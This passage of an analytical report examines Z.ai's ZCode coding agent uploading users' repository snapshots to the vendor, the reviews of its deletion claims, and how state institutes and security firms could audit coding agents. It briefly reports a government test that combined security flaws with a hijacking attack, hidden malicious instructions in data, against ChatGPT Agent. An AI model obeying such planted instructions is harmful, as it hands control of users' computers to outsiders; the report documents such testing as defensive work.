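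The first three rows add up to the 86.6% taken up by the folder where Git keeps its data. Most of that folder was a cache of large files. The history itself was about 30% of the snapshot, or roughly 100 MB, which is still plenty to hold old passwords. 林 and 郑 explain that ZCode had filters to leave out key files and anything over 1 MB, but the client included everything in Git's folder before applying them. A password that a developer had committed and later deleted would therefore have gone into the package.

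ferstar found that ZCode took these snapshots before each prompt and again after each task, up to 62 times in one active session. When ferstar deleted the waiting package, ZCode built a new one within half an hour.

### A key that only the vendor holds

ZCode encrypted each package with a one-time key, then encrypted that key with a public key from Z.ai's server. Only the matching private key could decrypt the one-time key, and it never left Z.ai's side, so ferstar could not read a package made from ferstar's files and stored on ferstar's own disk.

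ferstar argues that such a key has exactly one purpose, which is to let the server read users' code whenever it wants. The arrangement does prove that Z.ai was able to read every package it received. Encryption protected the code from someone intercepting it on the way, or from a thief who got into the storage without the key, but it gave no protection from Z.ai. Whether Z.ai used that ability for anything improper is a separate matter. A server that writes documentation about a project has to read the project, and that was one of the purposes Z.ai gave. The key fits much less well with another stated purpose, restoring earlier versions on the user's machine, because the client couldn't open its own snapshots.

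The key also affects what users can check afterwards. The Indian Express article *China’s Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue* reports that users complained they could not inspect their uploaded files or confirm the deletion themselves.

The same design also gave Z.ai a way to offer unusually good proof of deletion. If a vendor destroys the private key, a step called cryptographic erasure, every encrypted package becomes unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups. A reviewer can watch the vendor destroy the key and check the key system's records for earlier exports. Cryptographic erasure does not affect copies already decrypted, or anything derived from them, such as a search index. ZCode's keys had version numbers, so there may have been several to destroy. Z.ai's public summary of its reviews does not mention the keys.

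### Z.ai's explanation and what it left open

Z.ai apologised on the evening of 18 September, the day ferstar's article appeared. It traced the problem to its codebase indexing feature, which was meant to build an index on the user's machine. The index was for restoring earlier versions and for Repo Wiki, a tool that writes project documentation. Z.ai said that generating a Repo Wiki page could trigger an upload, but that it destroyed the data as soon as the page was finished. It also said that the feature had been on by default at launch and that the problem was now fixed.

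林 and 郑 find several mismatches between this account and the technical findings. An index built locally does not need an upload. ferstar saw snapshots before each prompt, whether or not anyone was generating documentation. Z.ai's own documentation now states that Repo Wiki does not read a project's history, which leaves the contents of the packages unexplained. The privacy policy covered files that users submit "through conversation", which does not include background snapshots.

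The release notes for ZCode 3.12.2, dated 16 September, listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads". Engineers are unlikely to tune the memory use of an upload they don't know about, so Z.ai was evidently maintaining it as a normal feature two days before the story broke. Z.ai deleted the entry after the dispute began, which is why a reviewer should save the vendor's release notes, documentation and policies on the first day of a review.

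Z.ai's promise of immediate destruction also has a gap. The company said that it destroyed the data once it had generated a documentation page. But if ZCode took a snapshot before every prompt, most uploads probably had no corresponding documentation page, and the promise does not cover them. Those uploads may have expired automatically after a day or stayed in the bucket indefinitely. An auditor could find out in a few minutes by checking the bucket's settings and deletion records.

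According to Feng's analysis, ZCode requested upload credentials from the server at every prompt and uploaded only if the server granted them. Z.ai could therefore collect from all users, a sample or nobody without changing the client. To find out which users were affected, a reviewer would need the server's rule for granting credentials and the history of changes to that rule.

林 and 郑 also consider whether Z.ai wanted the data for training. It would have been valuable because a project's history pairs each change with a reason for it, snapshots around each task record whether the user kept the model's work, and private projects that no model has seen make good test material. But they argue that a company collecting training data would take the prompts and code changes, not hundreds of megabytes of cached images. They conclude that an aggressive product decision and lazy engineering fit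 the evidence better than a deliberate plan. This seems right as a guess about intent, but a company can collect data carelessly and find a use for it later.

### The findings of 21 September

On Monday 21 September, Z.ai published the source code and announced the results of two outside reviews. The reviewers were the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with China's industry ministry, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company. DoNews' *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (2026) printed the full statement, which contains Z.ai's two-paragraph summary of the findings rather than the reviewers' own reports.

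According to the statement, CAICT confirmed that the storage bucket "zcode-prod" held no data. NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the bucket and everything in it. These findings can both be true if CAICT checked first, Z.ai then deleted the empty bucket, and NSFOCUS checked afterwards. The statement gives no times, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened or whether CAICT meant by "no data" that the bucket no longer existed.

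NSFOCUS's finding is a bit stronger, because cloud services generally won't delete a bucket that still contains files or old versions of them. Both findings concern a single bucket. "Prod" usually means a live system, and companies often run separate test and analysis systems that receive copies of live data. A proper storage inventory would show whether Z.ai had any such systems, but the statement does not mention an inventory or say where the bucket was. Some companies had asked Z.ai whether their code had left China, according to 联合早报's *卷入偷传数据风波 智谱上线中国最严格数据保护机制*, and the Indian Express describes the servers as overseas.

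Both reviewers also looked at version 3.14.0 of the client. CAICT found that Z.ai had removed Repo Wiki and cut the path that created and uploaded snapshots. NSFOCUS found no function that could trigger a snapshot or send files out. By sending files out, NSFOCUS presumably meant background uploads, since a coding agent has to send file contents to the model. These findings are the easiest for outsiders to check, by testing the client and reading the published code.

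The statement's other two claims, that Z.ai had retained none of the code and had never trained on it, come from Z.ai alone. They appear just above the reviewers' findings, so a quick reader could easily mistake them for part of the reviews. The table shows what each finding supports and what it leaves open.

| Finding, as Z.ai reports it | What it supports | Past access | Copies and backups | Training |
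|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT: the bucket held no data | The bucket was empty when CAICT looked | No evidence; an empty bucket does not show who read the files earlier | No evidence about other buckets or backups; old versions only if CAICT checked for them | No evidence |
| NSFOCUS: Z.ai deleted all objects and the bucket | That bucket no longer existed when NSFOCUS looked | No evidence, and any logs kept in the bucket went with it | Makes old versions in that bucket unlikely; no evidence about copies elsewhere | No evidence |
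| Both: client 3.14.0 has no snapshot upload | This version will not add new snapshots | No evidence | No evidence | Cuts off this source for future training; no evidence about the past |
| Z.ai: no retention and no training | Z.ai is publicly committed to the claim | Not addressed | Z.ai's word | Z.ai's word |

So the reviews give fair support to the claims that the uploads had stopped and that their main storage location was gone, but almost no support to the claims about what happened to the code between upload and deletion, which is what the affected developers most needed to know.

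The review was also quick. Z.ai apologised on a Friday evening and said it had invited the reviewers after finishing its corrections. At 8:07 on Monday, 钛媒体's *智谱回应数据隐私争议* reported that CAICT had been invited to carry out an audit focused on data retention. By 10:17 the Hong Kong news agency etnet had published the results. A weekend is long enough to look into a storage account and inspect one version of a client, but not to interview the engineers, trace the training data and go through months of access logs, unless the reviewers had started before the fix.

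Z.ai could have offered more without publishing anyone's code. Its server gave each permitted upload a snapshot number, and Alibaba's storage notified it of each arrival. A reviewer with both lists and the deletion records could check that

archives received = archives deleted + archives remaining.

Suppose the notifications show 80,000 arrivals, the deletion records show 79,400 deletions, and the bucket is empty. Then 600 archives are unaccounted for, and the reviewer has to find out whether someone moved them or the log is incomplete. Matching counts would not rule out copies, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The reviewer would look for copies in the access logs.

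### What the published code adds

ZCode's source release went further than Grok Build's because it included the back end as well as the client, according to Securities Times' *智谱宣布ZCode完成安全整改，股价拉升翻红* (2026). The article quotes analysts at the brokerage CSC Financial, who thought publishing the code let anyone verify security promises that nobody could verify before. That is true of the new client, but outsiders cannot confirm that the servers run the published code.

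The commit history would show when the upload code was added, who approved it and what reason they gave. Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, cites the researcher who found the uploads as saying that the ZCode release, like Grok Build's, left this history out. The omission may be innocent, since old commits can contain passwords and employees' names. A reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could still read the internal history, which may be the best single source on intent.

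On 20 September, Z.ai also announced a zero-data-retention option for business and developer customers of its model platform. According to 联合早报, it covers what customers send to a model and what the model returns. It has exceptions for batch processing and stored files, and Z.ai may keep data for 30 days or more to comply with the law or investigate abuse. The option would not have helped ZCode's users much, because the snapshots went to storage separately from the model requests.

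### Deleting the data before anyone examines it

Z.ai deleted the uploads before it called in the reviewers, so they could not open a sample of packages to see what they contained or check when the oldest one had arrived. Z.ai claimed to destroy uploads immediately. That claim was false if the bucket still held old files before the deletion, and probably true if it held only uploads from the last few minutes. The deletion removed the evidence in either case, including any that would have supported Z.ai's claim.

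Z.ai still had good reasons to delete the code quickly. Users wanted it gone, and each extra day of storage gave an intruder or a curious employee another chance to read it. The law also favors prompt deletion. When the GDPR requires a company to erase personal data, the company must do so without undue delay, and China's Personal Information Protection Law requires deletion once the data has served its purpose or the user withdraws consent.

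Neither law forces a company to delete evidence before anyone can examine it. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people ask a company to keep their data but stop using it, for example when they need it for a legal claim. Under the Chinese law, where deletion is technically difficult, a company must stop all processing except storage and security measures. Courts can also order companies to keep data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

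A vendor can meet most of both demands by keeping the records and deleting the contents, in this order:

1. Stop the uploads and cut off all staff and programs from the stored files.
2. Give the reviewer a list of the files with their sizes, upload times, accounts and hashes, along with the access, deletion and key logs. The reviewer keeps a copy where the vendor cannot change it.
3. Tell affected users what the vendor holds, and give them a short time to ask for a copy or object to the deletion.
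4. Let the reviewer open a small sample, with the owners' consent, to establish what the uploads contained.
5. Delete the files and destroy the keys while the reviewer watches.
6. Follow the access logs to any place that received a copy, and repeat the deletion there.

This would take a week or two. The list is sensitive because folder names can reveal customers and unannounced products. The hashes would help identify a stray encrypted package that turned up later, but would not match a decrypted copy. If the vendor believes even two weeks is too dangerous, it can hand over the list and the logs, then delete the uploads immediately. That loses the sample but preserves the dates, the number of uploads and the record of who read them.

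### The reports that Z.ai promised

On 21 September, Z.ai said it would soon release the full security assessment report, according to The Indian Express. 钛媒体 reported that the company also promised to publish a code security audit every month.

A week later, Z.ai said that it had removed the upload path and deleted the cloud data, according to IT之家's *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据，赠送用户多张重置卡和 1 亿 Token*. The company also promised that nothing would go to the cloud unless the user started the upload, and it gave users extra usage allowances. The article mentions no audit report. Neither the full report nor any monthly one seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is not known what CAICT and NSFOCUS examined.

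By 28 September the published code had also reached version 3.14.3, so the two reviews were already out of date for anyone who had updated. Monthly reports would help with that, but not necessarily with checking storage, because even a thorough audit of code security can leave out the vendor's storage accounts.

If the full report does come out, its value would depend partly on whether the reviewers logged in to Alibaba's console with their own access or watched a Z.ai employee share a screen, since an employee can choose which account to open. Readers also need to know which accounts and regions the reviewers searched, whether versioning or copying to other regions had ever been on, and what the logs recorded before the deletion. If the report only repeated the sentences of 21 September with an official stamp, it would confirm who wrote them but add no other evidence.

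### Grok Build's deletion promise

SpaceXAI faced the same problem in July and handled it with less outside review. Axios reported that Elon Musk promised all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Neither Axios nor Cantina describes any outside review of that deletion.

Grok Build's servers offered a lookup that ZCode's users did not have. It showed whether an object existed at an uploaded archive's storage path. Grok Build's logs recorded those paths, so users could check their own archives. Cantina used the lookup about two hours after SpaceXAI's announcement and found that the service still recognised some of the paths. Cantina could not download any source code, and said it had not proved that permanent deletion had failed.

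This caution was sensible. SpaceXAI had said only that deletion had started, and two hours is a short time to clear a large store. The lookup may also have used a separate list of files that SpaceXAI had not yet updated. Google, whose cloud held the files, allows itself up to 180 days under its standard terms to finish deleting customer data. So nobody could have truthfully reported in July that nothing remained.

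Cantina published instructions with which users could run the same check on their own machines. They sort each repository into one of several results, and the caveats attached to these are worth copying for any similar test:

- An archive in the upload queue may never have reached the server.
- If the service recognises a path, that proves only that it still has a record of the object.
- If the service does not recognise a path, copies may survive in backups, in replicas or in data derived from the archive.
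- If the local logs are missing, the check can overlook uploads that took place.

A reviewer could learn more from such a lookup by adding controls. Querying an invented path would confirm that the service can return "missing" at all. The reviewer could also upload a harmless test archive, confirm that the service recognises it, ask the vendor to delete it and record how long the result takes to change. Repeating the original query every day for a month would show whether the deletion was progressing. The vendor could still make the lookup return "missing" for everything while keeping all the files, so the test is good at detecting a stalled deletion but not a deliberate lie.

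Z.ai provided more evidence of deletion than SpaceXAI because it let outsiders look at its storage. SpaceXAI's users could run a check themselves, without relying on a reviewer the vendor had invited. A careful vendor could offer both, but neither would show who had read the code before it was deleted.

### How VPN providers' no-logging claims are audited

The closest precedent comes from virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN carries a customer's internet traffic through the provider's servers, so the provider could record which sites the customer visits. Many providers promise not to keep these records, but customers can't check this from their own computers. Since the late 2010s, providers have hired outside auditors to check it.

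In a typical example, Deloitte reviewed NordVPN in late 2022 under ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors examining something other than financial accounts. Its staff spent about three weeks interviewing NordVPN employees and inspecting server configurations and technical logs. They covered ordinary servers and several specialised kinds, and concluded that the systems matched the company's description of its no-logs policy.

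The auditors examined the machines that would have done the logging and talked to the people who ran them, which is much more than looking at one empty bucket. The review still had considerable limits. Deloitte compared the systems with NordVPN's own description, so it could have missed a practice that the description left out. The conclusion applied only to the systems as they stood during those weeks, and an engineer could have switched logging on the day after. NordVPN makes the full report available only to customers who log in. It has since commissioned further reviews, which is the usual remedy for the time limit.

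Auditors can also report on a period instead of a date. They sample several months of records, such as every tenth configuration change, and test whether the controls worked throughout. This costs more but suits a coding agent much better, because remote settings can change the agent's behaviour between visits.

Law enforcement investigations have also tested some VPN companies' claims. PureVPN advertised that it kept no logs, but in 2017 the FBI used the company's records to link a cyberstalking suspect's home and workplace to the same account. PureVPN had meant that it did not log the sites people visited, but it did keep connection records, so its case is mostly a warning about how such claims are worded. In 2023 Swedish police arrived at Mullvad's office with a search warrant for customer data and left without any, according to the company. A search like that is better evidence than a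 scheduled audit in one respect, because the company does not choose the date.

Auditing a coding agent vendor's storage differs from auditing a VPN's in two ways. A VPN can work without storing any traffic, and some providers run their servers entirely from memory so that a restart wipes them. Coding agent vendors have legitimate reasons to store some data, such as letting a user resume a session, so their reviewers have to compare what is stored with a list of what the vendor may keep, rather than confirm that nothing is stored. The second difference is that no-logging auditors check whether a system keeps records now, while ZCode's users wanted to know what had happened to data that Z.ai already had.

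To test what the vendor stores and deletes now, a reviewer can extend the canary test from the previous section to the vendor's systems. The reviewer sends a canary through the agent from an ordinary account, waits a day, then uses administrator access to search the vendor's storage, logs and backups for it. A plain text search will miss compressed or encrypted files, so the reviewer also has to look for anything the vendor's systems wrote for that account during the test. After the stated retention period, the reviewer searches the same places again to see whether the canary is gone.

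## Government research institutes as reviewers

CAICT, one of the two reviewers Z.ai invited to examine ZCode, is a Chinese state research institute. Several other countries have public bodies that could do similar work, but none seems to have published a review of what a coding agent sends to its vendor.

A public institute can have several advantages over a private firm, though few institutes have all of them. It employs engineers who test products all year, and if taxpayers fund it, it doesn't need to please the vendor to win the next contract. Some of its staff may have security clearance, which helps when the vendor's records are secret or when an intelligence agency knows something relevant. It may also be able to pass its findings to a regulator that can issue fines.

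Institutes also do quite different jobs:

- A tester examines the product.
- A standard-setter writes the criteria that products should meet.
- A certifier decides whether a product meets the criteria and issues a certificate.
- An adviser to an enforcement body supplies a regulator with technical evidence.

An institute's authority in one job doesn't carry over to its others. CAICT tested ZCode without published criteria and didn't issue a certificate that anyone could later withdraw. Combining jobs can also cause problems, because an institute that wrote a standard has some reason to overlook gaps in it, and a vendor may be less open with an institute that reports to a regulator.

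### CAICT's position in the Chinese state

CAICT's dispute with the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), provides the clearest account of its legal position. CAICT's laboratory, CTTL, had tested radio equipment for the US market since 2007, and its results contributed to thousands of approvals, including some for Huawei and ZTE. The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2025) reports the laboratory's statement that its legal entity was CAICT, a public institution wholly owned by the People's Republic of China. In Chinese law, a public institution is a state body, neither a ministry nor a company, that provides services such as research or health care.

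CAICT is directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. New America's *Profile* (2018) describes it as the ministry's think tank, with significant regulatory roles. In one of these roles, CAICT runs the platform on which the ministry has mobile apps tested for improper data collection, a subject close to that of a coding agent review. The ministry publishes the names of offending apps and can have them removed from app stores. CAICT therefore has relevant experience and a direct connection to a regulator with enforcement powers.

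CAICT also has customers. Its description of itself in the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* refers to its "testing and certification business". Sigfox's *CTTL China Telecommunication Technology Labs* lists more than 500 staff and equipment worth 1 billion yuan at CAICT's laboratory for phones and other devices. CAICT's certification platform lists awards such as an "S++ Level" certificate for a Lenovo tablet intended to be easy on the eyes. In November 2025 CAICT announced that it had also led the drafting of national standards for the reliability of mobile devices, so it does all four jobs.

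It is unclear how much of CAICT's income comes from the state and how much from clients, or whether Z.ai paid for the ZCode review. Losing Z.ai as a client would presumably do CAICT little harm, but it needs the support of the ministry, which wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. That is a reason to ask for the full report, though not evidence that CAICT softened its findings.

In February 2026 the FCC stopped recognising the laboratory. Its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) rests entirely on ownership, because FCC rules exclude any laboratory that a "foreign adversary" owns or controls. The laboratory replied that the decision was political and that the FCC had no evidence against its quality or competence. The FCC had indeed not found a faulty test, but its rule doesn't require one, and ownership is a reasonable concern when a customer can't repeat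 the test. The order covers radio equipment, not software audits, but an American company would probably be just as suspicious of CAICT's opinion of a coding agent.

### The American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

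CAISSI's mandate is to examine adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which could well include a hidden upload in ZCode, but it does not clearly cover the same upload in an American product such as Grok Build. The centre has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model but does not appear to have published anything on ZCode.

However, the centre has tested agents. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* mentions an early evaluation of hijacking, in which an agent reads data with hidden malicious instructions. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had also tested ChatGPT Agent, a finished product that browses the web and runs commands. The testers found two security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was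 using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tested ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it access to non-public versions of those safeguards. The institute publishes research, selected evaluation results and Inspect, its free software for running tests. It has no legal power to demand access.

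The work on ChatGPT Agent shows that public testers can find serious flaws in a commercial agent and get them fixed quickly. But OpenAI wanted the flaws found, and neither institute was checking what OpenAI itself did with users' data, so we don't know how well public testers would do with a vendor that had something to hide.

### Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI

The best precedent for a government review of a vendor's own conduct is a study of telemetry in Windows 10, the usage data that Windows sends to Microsoft. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the study in 2018, and the security company ERNW did the analysis. The study described how the collection worked and concluded that users could stop it, but that ordinary people would find this difficult.

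In 2025 the BSI reported that three of the ten password managers it had examined stored passwords in a way that could, in theory, let the maker read them. ZCode's users had the same worry about the key that only Z.ai held.

German law allows the BSI to examine products on the market on its own initiative. It can demand technical information from the manufacturer, publish its findings and tell the public if the manufacturer refuses to cooperate. The BSI's study of Windows shows how much it can learn from a copy of the program. Finding out what a vendor stores on its servers would be much harder, especially if the vendor is abroad.

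France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs software evaluations through licensed laboratories. In 2024 it and the BSI jointly published advice on AI coding assistants, which warned that confidential data could leak through prompts. The two agencies did not test particular products for this advice.

| Body | Has it examined agent software? | Who can start a review? | Can it compel access? | What it publishes |
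|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Yes: ZCode's client and one storage bucket | Z.ai invited it; the ministry can assign work | The ministry has enforcement powers over apps | Standards and certificates; no full ZCode report so far |
| US CAISSI | Yes: hijacking tests and ChatGPT Agent | The centre, by agreement with the developer | No | Model assessments until 2026; has since stopped |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes: ChatGPT Agent's safeguards | The institute, by agreement with the developer | No | Research, tools and selected results |
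| BSI | No published test of a coding agent | The BSI itself; vendors can apply for certification | It can demand technical information | Product studies, guidance and certificates |
| ANSSI | No published test of a coding agent | Any sponsor that pays a licensed laboratory | Not through its certification scheme | Certification reports, if the sponsor agrees |

A customer who wants a review on a particular date can realistically use only the last of these, because the others choose their own subjects or need the vendor to invite them.

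### ANSSI's first-level certification, step by step

ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023) sets out a scheme known as CSPN, which limits both the time and the labour spent on each product. It works like this:

1. The sponsor writes a security target. This document names the exact version, the data that the product should protect, the attackers to consider and the security functions that should stop them. It must always list the host machine among the things to protect.
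2. The sponsor hires a laboratory that ANSSI has licensed for that type of product.
3. ANSSI reviews the application and can refuse it, for example if the security target is misleading.
4. The laboratory checks that the product does what the security target promises, then tries to defeat its protections. The standard budget is 25 person-days within eight weeks, plus 10 person-days if essential functions depend on cryptography. ANSSI can adjust the total to between 15 and 60.
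5. The laboratory sends its technical report to ANSSI, which can demand more work before accepting it.
6. If the product passes, ANSSI issues a certificate for that version, valid for three years. The sponsor decides whether to publish the certification report.

During testing, the sponsor cannot update the product or contact the laboratory unless the laboratory asks, and the sponsor sees no results until ANSSI has approved them. Other reviews could copy this rule, which prevents a vendor from persuading the testers to drop a finding while they are still working.

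*CESTI approval procedure* (Chochois and Magnin, 2015) describes the laboratories as private companies that must be independent of developers and sponsors. ANSSI's *Les centres d'évaluation pour la certification de sécurité de premier niveau (CSPN)* lists them with their fields, such as software, web and cryptography. ANSSI controls the criteria and the final decision but leaves the testing to the laboratories, so a small public staff can supervise much more testing than it could do itself.

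The sponsor doesn't have to be the developer, so a large customer or a group of customers could pay for an evaluation. They would still need the vendor's help if the laboratory required source code. If the vendor is the sponsor, it can propose a customer as an observer, and ANSSI decides whether to accept. The observer learns the results even if the vendor publishes nothing. This access is worth negotiating because when a product fails, ANSSI stops the process and informs the sponsor, and outsiders can't tell whether the product failed or was never submitted.

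### Could it fit software that changes every week?

Institute evaluation in its present form keeps up badly with frequent software releases. ZCode went from version 3.12.2 on 16 September to 3.14.3 by 28 September. An eight-week evaluation that began on the first date would have ended on 11 November, when few people still used the version it covered. 林 and 郑 make a similar complaint about annual audits, and add that some clients fetch new remote settings every hour.

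The main obstacle is delay, not cost. Evaluating a new version every week at 25 person-days each would take 1,300 person-days a year, or about six full-time testers, which a large vendor could easily afford. But each result would arrive up to eight weeks late. ANSSI has a cheaper procedure for deciding whether a new version can keep an existing certificate, but it suits a product with occasional small changes better than one that adds features every week.

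Some of ANSSI's eligibility rules would be useful anyway. ANSSI refuses products with an undeclared interface that the developer can use, and gives remote distribution of updates as an example. The sponsor can fix this by declaring the functions behind the interface so that the laboratory can test them. A vendor applying for a certificate would probably have to declare its remote settings under the same rule. That would have alerted the laboratory to Grok Build's upload switch, although the laboratory might have tested only whether an outsider could abuse it.

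The scheme can evaluate encryption, access control, logging and secure deletion, but not functions that analyse or filter files. It therefore could not certify a filter meant to keep passwords out of uploads, and such a filter was one of the things that failed in ZCode. An agent that depends on another company's service would also have trouble getting certified, because ANSSI wants users to be able to turn off such dependencies. ANSSI has a separate method for software that runs in the cloud.

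ANSSI suggests a more promising approach for products too complex to evaluate fully. The sponsor can treat all the unevaluated parts as compromised, then ask the laboratory to test whether a protective layer keeps them from doing harm. A coding agent vendor could build a small gate through which all outgoing traffic must pass. The gate would allow traffic only to declared addresses, limit its volume and keep a log that the user can read. The rest of the client could change every week while the gate stayed the same for months.

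Such a gate would have blocked Grok Build's 5 GiB transfer to a storage address, unless the vendor had declared that address. It could not detect an unnecessary file in a model request, since it has to let those requests through. The gate is only a proposal, and no coding agent seems to have gone through CSPN in any form.

What counts as harm also depends on the security target, and vendors are unlikely to list themselves there as attackers. But ANSSI refuses misleading targets, such as a firewall target that covers only the administrator's login. For the same reason, it should probably refuse a coding agent's target if it omits uploads to the vendor, though ANSSI's examples don't include that case.

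### The US agent standards initiative

CAISI launched its work on agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into voluntary guidelines for industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. NIST collected comments in March and April. By May the centre was also working on obstacles to using agents in health care, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*.

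The most concrete result so far is the set of ten design principles that NIST published on 27 October in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses to an earlier paper helped shape them. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, receives only minimal and temporary access, and leaves a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet all ten, and it has not yet published the practical guide that should follow.

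The initiative has so far produced principles, but no standard against which a reviewer could audit a coding agent. The principles also concern what the agent does with its permissions, whereas the uploaders in ZCode and Grok Build ran outside the agent's tool-calling loop. Even a complete record of the agent's actions might not have included the uploads.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a separate set of voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. It defines a control incident as significant action by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, so it too leaves out an upload that the vendor deliberately built in. It does recommend collecting and keeping evidence after an incident, which would have helped ZCode's reviewers.

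### How serious are the objections?

The American and Chinese institutes both have a duty to promote national industry. CAISSI's mandate includes ensuring US dominance of international standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAICT describes itself as a platform for industrial innovation and development. No public evidence shows that either has changed a finding to protect a company. But this duty can also affect which products an institute examines, and CAISSI's mandate is fairly explicit about that. Publishing the method helps guard against bias in findings about the client software, but much less in findings about data storage.

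A state may also want the data. Repositories from foreign companies would interest any intelligence service, and China's intelligence law requires organisations to support intelligence work. In the United States, NIST approved a method of generating random numbers in 2006 that the National Security Agency had promoted. After leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in it, NIST advised against using the method and later withdrew it. A commissioner can reduce the risk to customers' code by giving the institute file lists, hashes and access logs instead of the code itself.

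Mutual recognition is the usual answer to low trust abroad, and it works between allies. France and Germany agreed in 2022 to recognise each other's fixed-time certificates, so a vendor can use one evaluation in both countries. Common Criteria, an older international arrangement for a more demanding type of evaluation, covers about thirty countries, but not China. These agreements make it cheaper to rely on an institute that a country already trusts, but they are unlikely to persuade an American customer to accept CAICT's findings.

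Government institutes have also done some joint testing. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025, a wider network of institutes ran joint tests of AI agents, including tests of whether they leaked sensitive information. These tests show that institutes can agree on a method and compare results, but the governments involved were friendly, and the institutes did not examine a coding agent vendor's servers.

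Britain's treatment of Huawei is better evidence that a distrustful state can review a foreign vendor. From 2010 Huawei ran a centre in England where security-cleared staff examined its code, and from 2014 a board led by British officials oversaw the work. The board published critical annual reports. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read matched the software in British networks. Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. A coding agent vendor might accept similar scrutiny to win government customers, but probably not for individual developers.

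Capacity is a more immediate problem, at least in the United States. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others hope that the connection will bring more money. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had still not released a voluntary testing framework finalised in August. A commissioner should not count on help from CAISSI at the moment.

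The hardest problem in reviewing the vendor itself is that access is voluntary, so a vendor with something to hide can decline. European law should partly change this. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations are due to apply from December 2027, requires products to process only the data they need for their intended purpose. This covers non-personal data too, so the Act could protect source code that the GDPR does not. National authorities will be able to demand the documentation they need to check compliance, and the Act also covers remote processing that a product depends on. Nobody has yet tested how far those powers reach into a coding agent vendor's servers.

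## Commercial security firms as reviewers

Customers who need a review by a certain date will usually have to hire a private firm. Security firms sell several quite different products, and most are designed to protect the client. As a result, a reviewer who finds an upload that the vendor built in on purpose may not report it.

### What each product would have caught

Suppose Grok Build's vendor had bought all five of the usual products in June 2026, while the agent was uploading whole repositories. These are the likely results:

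| Product | What the firm can conclude | Would it have caught the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code review | What the program can do, and under which conditions | Probably seen; reported only if the scope included the vendor's own collection |
| Penetration test | Which weaknesses the testers could exploit in the time available | Seen if the testers decrypted the client's traffic; probably not reported |
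| Reverse engineering | What the distributed program does, including code that rarely runs | Yes, if the firm looked for data leaving the machine |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the company's controls fit its own description and an accountants' standard | Unlikely |
| ISO 27001 certification | Whether the company manages security in the way the standard requires | Almost certainly not |

In a source code review, the firm reads code that the vendor supplies, but nobody reads all of it closely. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need more than 200 working days to read the 844,530 lines of Grok Build, so reviewers use search tools and concentrate on the parts relevant to their brief. A reviewer asked to list every place where the client opens a network connection would have found the upload quickly, while one asked to look for sandbox escapes might never have opened that folder.

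Penetration testers often route a program's traffic through a proxy, so they could well have noticed gigabytes going to a storage address. But they report weaknesses, which they usually rate by how an attacker could reach them and what the attacker would gain, and an upload that works as its designers intended has no attacker. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*, describes a white paper in which Alex Plaskett of the security firm NCC Group examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Plaskett tries to separate behaviour that the vendor intended from flaws that count as vulnerabilities. This makes sense when looking for flaws, since otherwise every agent that runs commands would count as broken. But it also means that a deliberate background upload would not count as a vulnerability, because the vendor intended it.

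The VS Code add-on CodeAudit AI uploaded pasted code. A penetration tester would certainly have reported its unencrypted connection, but the developer could then have encrypted the connection, passed the retest and gone on collecting the code.

Reverse engineering is the only one of the five that a customer can buy without the vendor's cooperation, although the licence terms may forbid it. Cantina used it to find Grok Build's collector. Firms also take on custom work, such as NSFOCUS's check of ZCode's storage bucket. Custom work is often the better purchase for reviewing what an agent does with data. For example, a customer could pay a firm to repeat cereblab's experiment every month.

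### A commissioned review of an AI browser

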